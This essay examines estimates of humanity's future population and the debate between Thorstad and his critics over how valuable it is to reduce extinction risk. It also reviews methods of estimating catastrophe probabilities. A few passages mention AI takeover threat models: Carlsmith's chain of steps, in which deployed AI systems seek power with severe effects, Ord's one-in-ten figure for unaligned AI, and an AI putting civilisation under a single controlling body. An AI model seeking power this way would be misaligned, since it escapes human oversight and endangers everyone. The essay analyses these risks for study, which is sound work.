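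11 × 10^9 lives per century × 10^4 centuries = 1.1 × 10^14 lives

or about 100 trillion. Mammal species typically last between one and ten million years, and the age of our own species suggests that natural disasters would end it less than once in 87,000 years. The million years is a rounded judgement from evidence like this. It leaves out the possibility that humanity destroys itself. Newberry replies that self-destruction can remove at most a million years from the average, whereas a civilisation that learned to protect itself might survive for hundreds of millions. A one per cent chance of lasting a billion years adds ten million years by itself.

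Newberry took the 11 billion from a United Nations projection for 2100 and assumed the population would stay at that level afterwards. The UN has since lowered its projection for 2100 to 10.2 billion, after a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to UN Geneva's *Growing or shrinking?* (2024). The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 per cent, up from around 30 per cent a decade earlier. The UN still listed that edition as its flagship report in September 2026.

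Births may be falling faster than that. IISD's *Global population to peak this century* reports the UN's 2024 figures, which put world fertility at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, roughly the replacement level that keeps a population stable. Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) gives 2.2 for 2025 and describes a UN low-birth scenario in which population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and drops to 7.0 billion by 2100. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think world fertility has probably already fallen below replacement, and on present trends they expect population to peak at about nine billion by 2056, according to APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*, a news report in Russian.

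Newberry's sum depends little on the level of a steady population, but a decline that never stops would change it enormously. If a population P shrinks by a constant fraction r each year, its future years of life add up to P ÷ r, however long the period.

| Population after 2100 | Lives over the next million years |
|---|---|
| Steady at 11 billion (Newberry) | 1.1 × 10^14 |
| Steady at 10.2 billion (UN, 2024) | 1.0 × 10^14 |
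| Steady at 7.0 billion (UN low-birth scenario) | 7 × 10^13 |
| 10.2 billion, shrinking by 0.1% a year | 1.0 × 10^11 |
| 10.2 billion, shrinking by 0.5% a year | 2 × 10^10 |

The last row corresponds to about 1.8 births per woman. At that rate, fewer than a thousand people would remain after some 3,200 years, even without a catastrophe. This isn't a forecast, because nobody can project fertility over thousands of years, and families that have more children would make up a growing share of later generations.

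Newberry defends 11 billion as conservative because most published estimates of how many people Earth can support exceed four billion, and some run to thousands of billions. But those estimates concern how many people could live on Earth rather than how many will, which is Newberry's own objection to Bostrom's figures. Future population also depends on birth rates, and women in rich countries have fewer than two children for reasons other than a lack of room on the planet.

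### How a small probability takes over the average

Newberry next considers futures in space. The Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so the Solar System could support some 2 × 10^19 people at once. Over an average of 2.5 billion years that makes about 10^27 lives. Newberry's figures for the Milky Way and the affectable universe are higher still. In the table below, the chance of one in a million for each space scenario is purely an illustration:

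| Future | Lives if it happens | Probability | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10^14 | nearly 1 | 10^14 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 10^-6 | 10^21 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^-6 | 10^30 |
| Affectable universe | 10^45 | 10^-6 | 10^39 |

The scenario in the last row almost certainly won't happen, but it adds a billion times as much to the average as the other three together. If a reader gives even odds to 10^14 and 10^45 future lives, the average is about half of 10^45. A compromise near 10^30 would be wrong because it averages the exponents instead of the lives.

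The physics therefore matters less than the *credences*, the degrees of belief assigned to each scenario. Tripling the volume of the affectable universe triples the figure in the last row, while lowering that scenario's probability from one in a million to one in a trillion divides the figure by a million. No evidence distinguishes those two probabilities. Newberry argues that standard physics permits travel between galaxies and that it would be too sceptical to call such travel close to impossible. That is a fair reason to assign the scenario a probability above zero, but it doesn't establish the probability's order of magnitude.

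Newberry's own headline estimate of around 10^30 future lives in expectation is hard to reconcile with this. It requires the chance of reaching 10^45 lives to be about 10^-15 or less. If the chance were one per cent, the average would be 10^43. The report gives no set of credences that leads to 10^30.

A reader who repeats the arithmetic will also find an error. Newberry multiplies the Solar System's capacity by the number of stars in the Milky Way, at least 10^11, and gets 10^25 people. The answer should be 2 × 10^30. The report's other columns confirm the error, since digital minds outnumber biological people by a factor of 10^4 on Earth and in the Solar System but by 10^9 in the galaxy. Correcting it changes the last two rows of the table to about 10^41 and 10^50.

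A worked example for "an extremely conservative reader" has a similar problem. This reader gives humanity a one in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System, rules out anything larger, and expects digital minds to receive a trillionth of all resources. Multiplying the inputs gives about 10^23 lives, but the report gives 10^28. The online model behind the example may use wide ranges whose averages exceed the report's best guesses, which would explain some of the difference. Newberry warns that the report is a working draft and probably contains errors. Even 10^23 is a billion times the Earth-bound figure, so the qualitative claim still holds.

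### Other civilisations

Bostrom assumes that no other civilisation is using the stars. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2017) calculates what happens if one is. In Olson's model, two civilisations expand at the same speed, and each keeps the galaxies it reaches first. If humanity set out just as astronomers saw a civilisation three billion light years away start to expand, that civilisation would already have covered much of the distance to us while its light was travelling here.

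A rival with a head start would leave humanity only part of the volume it could otherwise reach. By Olson's formula, that share is 35 per cent at half the speed of light, 6 per cent at 90 per cent of light speed, and 0.6 per cent at 99 per cent. Faster ships would extend humanity's range but also increase the advantage of the rival's head start, so humanity would get the most space if the limit on speed were about three quarters of light speed. Two such rivals at right angles in the sky would enclose humanity on every side at any speed above 76 per cent of light speed.

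These losses are large, but losing 99.4 per cent removes only about two orders of magnitude from 10^58. Astronomers have not found any such civilisation either, though one LessWrong reader brought up Robin Hanson's argument that fast-expanding civilisations may be common but still out of sight. Another reader suggested dividing the total by a thousand, which would leave 10^55. Competition could matter more for the argument about extinction than for the count, because if others would settle the same galaxies anyway, human extinction would partly change who lives there rather than how many do.

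### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter devised an objection that involves no astronomy. About 100 billion people have been born so far. People who regard their own place in the order of all human births, past and future, as random should be 90 per cent confident that they are not in the first tenth, and therefore that no more than a trillion people will ever live. On the same assumption, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in a thousand if 10^14 people will ever live, and one in 10^47 if 10^58 will.

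The first of Newberry's three replies is that the doomsday argument is contested, and that a rival principle, the self-indication assumption, cancels it. Under this principle, a person should consider a future with N people more probable in proportion to N, because more people means more chances to be one of them. The doomsday argument divides by N, so the two effects leave the original probabilities unchanged. Bostrom objects that the principle would also make people nearly certain, without any astronomical evidence, of whichever theory of the universe implies the most observers.

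The second reply is that, given infinite time, the doomsday argument implies an infinite average for the total number of people. In the argument's simplest form, the chance that the total exceeds N is 10^11 ÷ N, so each tenfold increase in the possible total adds the same 230 billion people to the average. But a finite cosmic endowment limits the number of increases. There are 47 tenfold steps between 10^11 and Bostrom's limit of 10^58, and together they add about 10^13 people. That is a tenth of Newberry's figure for Earth alone, so the reply doesn't help anyone who accepts Bostrom's limit.

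Newberry's third reply is that the argument only sets a starting point, which other evidence can override. In another common version, though, a person starts with probabilities based on all the ordinary evidence and then divides each by N. This cancels the extra weight that each of the four futures in the table above gets from its size, and the average drops from 10^39 lives to about 10^14. A reader who accepts this step lowers the average by 25 orders of magnitude without disputing any facts about stars or computers. Philosophers have argued over the step for decades, and an outsider can follow the dispute fairly easily but has no measurement that would settle it.

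### Whether a life is a usable unit

Newberry counts "human-life-equivalents". Because evolution and other changes will probably leave nobody recognisably human, Newberry explicitly assumes that the unit will keep its moral meaning over cosmological timescales. One LessWrong reader doubted this assumption in particular, because digital minds might be practically immortal, copy themselves, or feel pleasures far more intense than ours, and there might be swarms in which no individual thinks or suffers separately. The reader agreed that the future could be huge but felt that putting a number on it suggests more knowledge than anyone has.

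A defender could cite the 10^85 operations instead, since that figure doesn't depend on where one mind stops and the next begins. But nobody thinks operations are valuable in themselves, so drawing a moral conclusion still requires deciding how many operations make up a life worth counting. For a swarm, that number could differ from Bostrom's 10^27 by any factor.

Other readers of the republished passage did not share these doubts. One called 10^58 a conservative lower bound and thought the conclusion was too large for most people to take seriously. Bostrom does write "at least", but he means that an advanced civilisation could achieve at least that many lives if his assumptions hold, not that at least that many people will live. Arbital's inputs give a million times fewer possible lives.

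Another reader said they had basically no ability to reason about events so far away. They imagined a monk a thousand years ago who receives a true vision of the year 2000, and asked what the monk could usefully do with it. An advocate of the expected-value argument could answer that the monk needs only a rough probability that a great many people will be alive, not a detailed picture of our lives. But the probability of settling other galaxies has less evidence behind it than any other input, and the expected value depends on it more than on anything an astronomer can measure.

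## Does a vast future make reducing extinction risk vastly valuable?

A reader can accept that 10^16 people could live on Earth and still reject the claim that a tiny cut in extinction risk is worth a hundred million lives. Preventing a catastrophe this century saves the whole future only if nothing else destroys humanity afterwards. If later centuries are as dangerous as this one, most of those people will never be born, whatever anyone does today.

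Thorstad (2022) turned this point into a formal argument in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, using a model from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. He developed the argument in *High risk, low reward*, a paper for *Philosophy & Public Affairs*.

### A model with constant risk

Suppose that every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. Let V be the expected value of the future. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r. If it does, it gains one century's value and then faces the same prospects again:

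V = (1 − r)(v + V)

Solving for V gives

V = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 per cent, the expected future is worth four centuries. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr, and survivors can look forward to v + V, which equals v/r. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv

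Removing this century's risk entirely is worth one century, whatever the value of r. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it also shortens the future being protected. If r is 20 per cent, removing this century's risk adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries, a gain of one century. If r is 1 per cent, it adds one percentage point to the chance of a future worth a hundred centuries, which is the same gain.

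For absolute reductions, a high risk is a positive disadvantage. Taking one percentage point off a risk of 2 per cent gains half a century, and taking it off a risk of 20 per cent gains a twentieth. In Bostrom's scenario a century contains a billion lives, so lowering this century's risk from 20 per cent by his 10^-8 gains

10^-8 × 5 centuries × 10^9 lives = 50 lives

The planet could still support 10^16 lives, but the hundred million has gone.

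Thorstad doesn't conclude that the work is worthless. A century of human life is a great deal, and he allows that some projects may pay for themselves through their benefits to people alive today. His target is the claim that their value is astronomical. He also tests whether the result survives if later centuries are better than ours. The table gives the value, in present centuries, of a ten per cent cut in this century's risk:

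| Value of later centuries | Risk of 20% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grows in proportion to time | 0.5 | 50 |
| Grows with the square of time | 4.5 | 49,950 |
| Grows with the cube of time | 60.5 | 75 million |

Growth helps far more when risk is low, so it adds least to the case made by people who think extinction is likely. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, cutting it by a tenth in every future century would gain only five ninths of a century, and nobody knows how to achieve such a cut.

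These growth curves start slowly, though, and a commenter on the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* thought that unrealistic. The commenter argued that, judging by the Sun's energy alone, a century could eventually be worth a billion of ours, and that a civilisation might reach that level quickly and then stop growing. Thorstad replied that he had not considered growth of this shape. Suppose the jump comes after ten centuries and the risk stays at 20 per cent a century for ever. A ten per cent cut in this century's risk then adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving the century. The chance of surviving the next nine is 13 per cent, and the future from then on is worth four billion present centuries, so the cut is worth about ten million centuries. If the jump comes after a hundred centuries, it adds only 0.02 of a century to the value of the cut.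 The modest result thus depends on slow or late growth as well as constant risk.

### What the time of perils has to look like

Most people who think existential risk is high do not expect it to stay high. According to the *time of perils* hypothesis, whose name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries.

Suppose that the risk is 20 per cent for two centuries and 0.1 per cent in every century after that. A ten per cent cut now adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving this century, the chance of surviving the next is 80 per cent, and the safe future is worth 999 centuries:

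0.02 × 0.8 × 999 = 16 centuries

The text of Thorstad's penultimate draft gives 160 centuries for this case, but his table and formula give 16. The figure of 160 corresponds to a later risk of 0.01 per cent.

| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

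Risk must therefore fall soon and by a large amount. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive. The second has about one chance in 10^35 of surviving the year and would do better to enjoy the time left.

But the risk could fall gradually. Suppose the risk in each century is 20 per cent divided by the century's number, which makes it 20 per cent this century, 10 per cent in the next and 6.7 per cent in the third. Calculated in a spreadsheet, the expected future is about 430,000 centuries within Bostrom's billion years, and removing this century's risk adds about 107,000 more. Long perilous periods look hopeless in Thorstad's table because he holds the risk at 20 per cent until the period ends.

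### Why risk might fall

Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had outgrown its wisdom, and Ord hopes that civilisation will mature, becoming more patient, prudent and united even if individuals change little. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a fall in risk of several orders of magnitude. He also tries to put a limit on how much unity could reduce risk, arguing that a country with 5 per cent of the world's people bears 5 per cent of the loss from extinction, so a united humanity would have twenty times as much reason to prevent it. He writes that many countries are at least that large, but only India and China are. For a country with 1 per cent of the world's people, the factor is a hundred, but even a hundredfold increase in concern would not guarantee a hundredfold drop in risk.

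In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that as people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so a society that uses its resources well will move workers and research into safety. In his model, risk may rise for several centuries but then falls exponentially towards zero, provided that consumption doesn't raise risk much faster than safety spending lowers it. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils. He objects that consumption creates the danger in the model, whereas the people who give high estimates of risk mostly fear new technology, and safety research produces new technology too. For example, a system that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it, which is why Ord himself is wary of developing such a system. There is also little reason to expect societies to spend their resources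 as well as the model requires, because each country receives only part of the benefit of global safety and so has a motive to leave the cost to others.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts all natural risks together at one in 10,000 per century, against a total existential risk of one in six. Removing all natural risks would lower the total from 16.67 to 16.66 per cent. Thorstad doubts that a Martian colony would stop a hostile superintelligence or an engineered pathogen that had already overcome everyone on Earth. Colonies separated by light years might have time to prepare, but humanity will not have them for many centuries.

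The remaining reason is that a sufficiently capable AI system might put civilisation under the control of one body able to manage every other danger. *High risk, low reward* sets this possibility aside in a footnote as too complicated for a single paper, and Thorstad limits his claim to arguments that do not appeal to AI in a summary from August 2022. This is a serious gap, because he has replied to the reasons that many of the people he is answering rely on least. They regard AI as both the largest source of risk and the most likely way for risk to end.

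Past levels of extinction risk help only a little in predicting whether it will stay high. One commenter on the forum version argued that risk must have been low for most of human history, since we have survived. If it is high now, the commenter said, it may stay high or fall again, and neither seems much more likely in advance. Another replied that risk would stay high for a long time if it followed either a steady upward trend or a slow cycle. The first commenter conceded that such patterns might justify being 90 to 99.9 per cent sure that risk will stay high, but not more.

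### The three corrections

Thorstad's working paper on three mistakes applies the same reasoning to published estimates. The journal *Ethics* published the final version, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, in 2024.

He begins with the difference between the risk in one period and the *cumulative risk*, the chance that a catastrophe happens at some point in a long stretch of time. Over N centuries the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − r)^N. Bostrom's reduction of 10^-8 makes sense only as a cut in cumulative risk over a billion years, or ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long, the risk per century has to satisfy

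(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10^-8

which gives r ≈ 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad prints 1.6.) That is about a hundred thousand times lower than 20 per cent. A reduction that sounds negligible therefore presupposes that humanity stays extraordinarily safe for ten million centuries, far beyond the few that people alive today can influence.

His next correction is for *background risk*, the existential risk that remains, now and in later centuries, after a particular danger has been reduced. Millett and Snyder-Beattie credited each biological catastrophe averted with saving a million years of human survival, or 10,000 centuries. If the total risk is 20 per cent per century, averting a catastrophe saves only five centuries on average. That is 2,000 times less, so the lowest estimated cost of their $250 billion programme rises from about twelve cents per year of life to $250. If the total risk is 1 per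 cent per century, averting a catastrophe saves a hundred centuries on average, and the costs are a hundred times the original estimates.

| Method of estimating biological risk | Original cost per year of life | Total risk of 20% | Total risk of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of experts | $0.125–$5 | $250–$10,000 | $25–$500 |
| Laboratory research | $31–$1,600 | $62,000–$3.2 million | $3,100–$160,000 |
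| Extrapolation from past attacks | $18–$50 | $36,000–$100,000 | $1,800–$5,000 |

These figures assume that the programme lowers biological risk in this century only. Apart from rounding, they differ from Thorstad's only in the first row, where he dropped a zero in copying. His upper limits there are $1,000 and $50, which understate his own case. His lowest figure in the last column is $13, but that would require a biological risk of 2 per cent within a total risk of 1 per cent. He also calculates a more generous version, in which the programme lowers biological risk in every future century. The survey's lowest cost is then $50 at a total risk of 20 per cent, and at 1 per cent most of the costs are close to the original ones.

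Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100. Every figure in the 20 per cent column is higher. Many governments would still pay some of the lower amounts, since they value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, but a donor choosing between reducing extinction risk and funding malaria nets would have a reason to prefer the nets.

Thorstad's last correction is to drop the assumption that the population will be as large as resources allow. He cites a projection by the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. The philosopher William MacAskill had suggested 5 × 10^16 future people. Thorstad also tries a scenario that favours his opponents, in which people settle other planets. Christian Tarsney had modelled a civilisation that spreads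 through space at a tenth of the speed of light, and found that work on extinction risk does more good than global health spending if the risk per century is below about 1.3 per cent. Thorstad assumes instead that settlers take a thousand years to fill a planet before they move on to the next star, five light years away. The risk then has to be below 0.15 per cent for work on extinction risk to do more good.

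### The replies

Toby Ord replied to Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum that these are disagreements about modelling assumptions, not mistakes. On cumulative risk, he pointed out that the project Bostrom is valuing doesn't have to bring about the long safe period, as long as there is some chance that it happens anyway. The nautilus family has lasted 500 million years, so very low risks do occur in nature. Ord thinks a one-in-a-million chance that humanity reaches risk that low would be enough for Bostrom's argument, and his own estimate of that chance is much higher.

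The nautilus shows that such survival is possible, but it is one lineage chosen because it lasted, out of a great many that did not. And one in a million is not enough to rescue Bostrom's figure. If survivors of this century have that chance of going on to all 10^16 lives, a cut of 10^-8 in this century's risk gains

10^-8 × 10^-6 × 10^16 = 100 lives

To gain a hundred million, the cut would have to be a whole percentage point.

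Ord's defence of Millett and Snyder-Beattie is stronger. A 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus adds 1.25 million years to humanity's expected lifespan by itself, which is more than the million they assumed. The weak point, which Thorstad mentions in a footnote, is that they estimated the danger and the length of the future separately. Worlds with a high biological risk probably also have short futures, and if so, multiplying the two averages overstates the benefit. Ord said he would have liked to see this criticism developed.

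The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell generalises Ord's point in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025). A scenario with enormous stakes adds a lot to an expected value even at a probability of 1 per cent, so calling the arguments for the time of perils "inconclusive", as Thorstad did, is not enough. If the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries and one in a million per century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16,000 centuries. At a credence of 1 per cent, that scenario still contributes 160 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if risk stays constant. The two scenarios contribute equally only when the credence falls to about 1 in 160,000.

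But the scenario has to be one in which risk is high now and low later. A 1 per cent chance that risk is already low and always will be makes the expected future huge, but it doesn't make a proportional cut in risk more valuable, because under constant risk the cut is worth fv whatever r is. Even the favourable scenario doesn't restore the original claim, since a 1 per cent credence in it, with Bostrom's billion people and his 10^-8 reduction in risk, gives a gain of about 80,000 lives.

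Thorstad answered in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025). He says the versions of the time of perils behind the largest estimates combine four claims: that risk is now 10 to 20 per cent per century, that it will drop within a few centuries, that it will drop by four or five orders of magnitude, and that it will stay that low without exception for a million or even a billion years. He sees no reason to give this combination a starting probability of 1 per cent, or even 10^-5. There are countless detailed stories about the far future, and most are incompatible with one another, so most must have tiny probabilities. His example is a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He adds that each appeal to a small chance lowers the estimated value by orders of magnitude, and that his opponents also appeal to small chances when discussing population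 size and disputed moral theories.

The carols are a poor comparison, because people have strong reasons to make the world safer and no reason to tie everyone up and sing to them. Chappell replied to Thorstad that neither side may treat its own starting probabilities as the default and leave the other to prove its case. He also denied having argued for any particular probability, saying he used the 1 per cent to explain how expected value works. Chappell is right on that narrower point, and *High risk, low reward* does not establish a probability low enough to make the time of perils irrelevant.

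In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) supposes a 10 per cent chance that near-zero risk is achievable, perhaps through advanced AI, and a 10 per cent chance that humanity achieves it after averting a given catastrophe. Together these divide the value of preventing the catastrophe by a hundred, which hardly matters to someone who starts from 10^52 future lives. The arithmetic is correct, but the post gives little evidence for either probability. As a commenter noted, this also changes the argument, which originally required only a dangerous technology and a large future. It now requires a technology powerful enough to end all other dangers, and readers who do not expect superintelligence have no reason to accept that.

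### How long the premise went unnoticed

Bostrom's calculation appeared in 2013, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate in 2017, and Thorstad's first working paper in March 2022. Anyone who remembers school mathematics can follow Thorstad's algebra, but a reader who checked Bostrom's multiplication would have found no error in it. The multiplication leaves out the risk in later centuries, and a reader who checked only the numbers on the page would have missed that omission.

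Some specialists had seen the point earlier. Ord had worked with the constant-risk model himself, and he reminded Thorstad that *The Precipice*, Ord's 2020 book on existential risk, already says (p. 275) that a high risk per century makes it less valuable to reduce the risk in any one century. Thorstad, who made the point central to an argument, was also an insider. He worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which had also published Newberry's estimate of future lives and the case for longtermism by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whose figures he criticises.

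Once the model was published, people without that background could work with it. In the discussion of Chappell's essay, one commenter argued that a long future requires absurd confidence about the safety of distant centuries. Two days later, the same commenter worked through the series and withdrew the objection, having found that risk needs to fall only in proportion to 1/N for the expected future to be infinite. But the sum can be infinite and still grow very slowly. If the risk is one half this century, one third in the next and one quarter in the one after, the sum reaches only about 16 centuries in a billion years. The earlier series, 20 per cent divided by the number of the century, reaches 430,000 centuries because its risk in distant centuries is about five times lower. A spreadsheet is enough to calculate these totals, but not to determine which of the two series, if either, describes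 the risks that humanity faces.

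## Can anyone check the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened?

Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can work out its probability by counting past cases. But people have survived the dangers that have always existed for a long time, which limits how high the yearly risk from them can be. Nearly all of the estimated risk comes from dangers that people have created, and these are too recent for us to learn much from having survived them so far.

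### What survival so far can show

The formula for surviving N centuries at a constant risk, (1 − r)^N, works equally well for years. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used it to limit the risk from natural disasters in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 the chance is

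(1 − 1/87,000)^200,000 = 0.10

A risk higher than that is possible, but it would mean humanity has been lucky. The genus *Homo* goes back about two million years, which by the same test gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 per year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 per century, close to the 1 in 10,000 that Ord gives for all natural risks together. Readers have to trust palaeontologists for the ages, but if an age is wrong by a factor of two, the limit changes only by the same factor.

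One objection is that anyone alive to calculate the risk would find an unbroken record of human survival, even if the risk had been enormous. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore compared their limits on the risk with evidence that doesn't depend on our survival, such as how long other mammal species last, and found that the two agree.

The same test rules out almost no estimates of the extinction risk from nuclear weapons, which have existed for 81 years. A yearly risk of 2.8 per cent, which amounts to 94 per cent over a century, would still leave a 10 per cent chance of surviving this long. Engineered pathogens and advanced AI have an even shorter history.

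### Ord's one in six

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates the chance that each of several dangers will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years:

| Danger | Chance |
|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each |
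| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

A reader can check the total. If the dangers are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is

0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999² = 0.82

which leaves a risk of 18 per cent, near enough to one in six. The same sum without AI gives 9 per cent, so about half of the headline number depends on one judgement. The "unforeseen" and "other" dangers come to 5 per cent between them. No one can look up evidence on a danger that nobody has foreseen.

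Ord says these figures draw on knowledge and judgement beyond what he could set out in the book's chapters, so even a reader who has studied them all can't derive the figures. He also warns readers not to treat the numbers as completely objective, and says each could easily be three times too high or too low.

The forum writer MichaelA points out in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* that three is a small factor for such a question, and he suspects that even the order of magnitude may be uncertain. A commenter suggested that Ord had rounded to the nearest power of ten, which can put a number off by a factor of up to √10, or about 3.2. That could explain the factor of three for 1 in 1,000, but not for 1 in 30 or 1 in 50, which aren't powers of ten. MichaelA also couldn't tell which events the 1 in 10 for AI covers, so two people could agree on that number and mean different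 things by it. It clearly includes a system that seizes control, but perhaps not deliberate misuse of AI or a gradual loss of human influence.

### How researchers arrive at a probability

SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the available methods in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, rating them on rigour and three other criteria. Their ratings are below.

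| Method | What an outsider can inspect | Rigour |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and simple models | Data, assumed pattern, arithmetic | Low |
| Fault trees | Each step and its probability | Medium |
| Adapted scientific models | Inputs and code, given specialist skills | High |
| One person's judgement | Reasons, if the person gives any | Low to medium |
| Opinion surveys | Questions, sample, spread of answers | Medium |
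| Structured elicitation | The same, plus reasons and revisions | Medium to high |
| Prediction markets | Price and rules | Medium |

The easiest methods to inspect are not the most reliable. Two teams used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from influenza research, and their results differed by a factor of more than 10 million. An outsider can trace such a gap to the inputs but may not know whose inputs are better. Scientific models of the climate or influenza are more rigorous, but scientists rarely designed them for extreme outcomes, and few outsiders could tell whether someone had adapted them well.

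A fault tree works backwards from a disaster through the failures that could produce it, and assigns a probability to each. Simpler estimates use a single chain of steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used such a chain for AI, and Hadshar, who wrote up tournament forecasts of AI risk with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists its first four steps:

- 65 per cent that it becomes possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI systems able to plan and pursue strategies
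- 80 per cent that there are strong incentives to build and deploy them
- 40 per cent that systems which don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do
- 65 per cent that some deployed systems seek power with severe effects, such as a trillion dollars of damage

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives the chance that all four steps happen, which is 13.5 per cent. Carlsmith's estimate for an existential catastrophe is lower, at 5 per cent, because a catastrophe requires further steps. With the steps separated, readers can say exactly where they disagree. Someone who would lower each of the four probabilities by a fifth gets 5.5 per cent instead of 13.5.

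Splitting a question into parts can also introduce errors. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver divided the race into six stages and gave Trump a 50 per cent chance of surviving each, for an overall chance of 1 in 64. But a candidate who survives one stage has shown strength that will help in the next. If Trump's chance rises to 80 per cent for each of the five stages after the first, his overall chance is 16 per cent.

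Almost half of the sources in the review, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument. Surveys pool such opinions, and an outsider can see how many people answered and how much they disagreed. But a group's median estimates can be inconsistent with each other. If researchers multiply the median chance that superintelligence appears by the median chance that it then kills everyone, the product may differ substantially from the same group's median for extinction by superintelligence.

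In structured elicitation, a facilitator makes experts give reasons, shows them each other's answers and lets them revise their own. Beard, Rowe and Fox want existential-risk researchers to use it more. In one unpublished study, David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people. At first they disputed that this could happen. Manheim asked for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and then what properties such a disease would need. All but one eventually gave usable estimates, and the exception argued that public health measures would always stop the disease in time. The questioning produced reasons that others could examine, but the experts refused to be quoted because they feared for their reputations.

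### When the argument itself may be wrong

Some calculated probabilities are so small that, if they mislead, the most likely cause is a mistake in the reasoning. titotal extrapolates from more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, much as Millett and Snyder-Beattie did from biological and chemical ones. The result is a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next fifty years, but titotal advises against taking it seriously because the data cover three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers seven more.

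Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg gave a formula for such cases in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which discusses whether the Large Hadron Collider could destroy the Earth. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety report usually states only P(X|A), the probability if its own reasoning is correct. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that the terrorism extrapolation is sound, and that if it isn't, the true risk is 1 in 100,000. Both numbers are invented for illustration. The total is

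3 × 10^-9 × 0.99 + 10^-5 × 0.01 ≈ 1.03 × 10^-7

This is more than thirty times the original figure, and 97 per cent of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Making the calculation more precise would therefore hardly change the total, but a second calculation by a different method could, because it would lower the chance that the conclusion rests on an error.

The formula can raise a small estimate far more than it can lower a large one. A 1 per cent chance of error can raise a risk of one in a billion by a factor of millions, but it can't lower any estimate by more than 1 per cent. To halve an estimate of one in six, a reader has to give at least even odds that the argument behind it fails. The formula also requires a value for P(X|not A), which can't be derived from the argument itself, so the reader has to rely on judgement. In the example, changing that value from 1 in 100,000 to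 one in a billion brings the total back to about 3 in a billion.

### A tournament for forecasters

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (March 2022) that forecasting tournaments were poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. Karger and Tetlock then helped run a tournament that tried to get round these problems, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which lasted from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on particular dangers or on existential risk in general, or *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts on questions that resolve within a few years. Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so the two numbers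 have probably been swapped.

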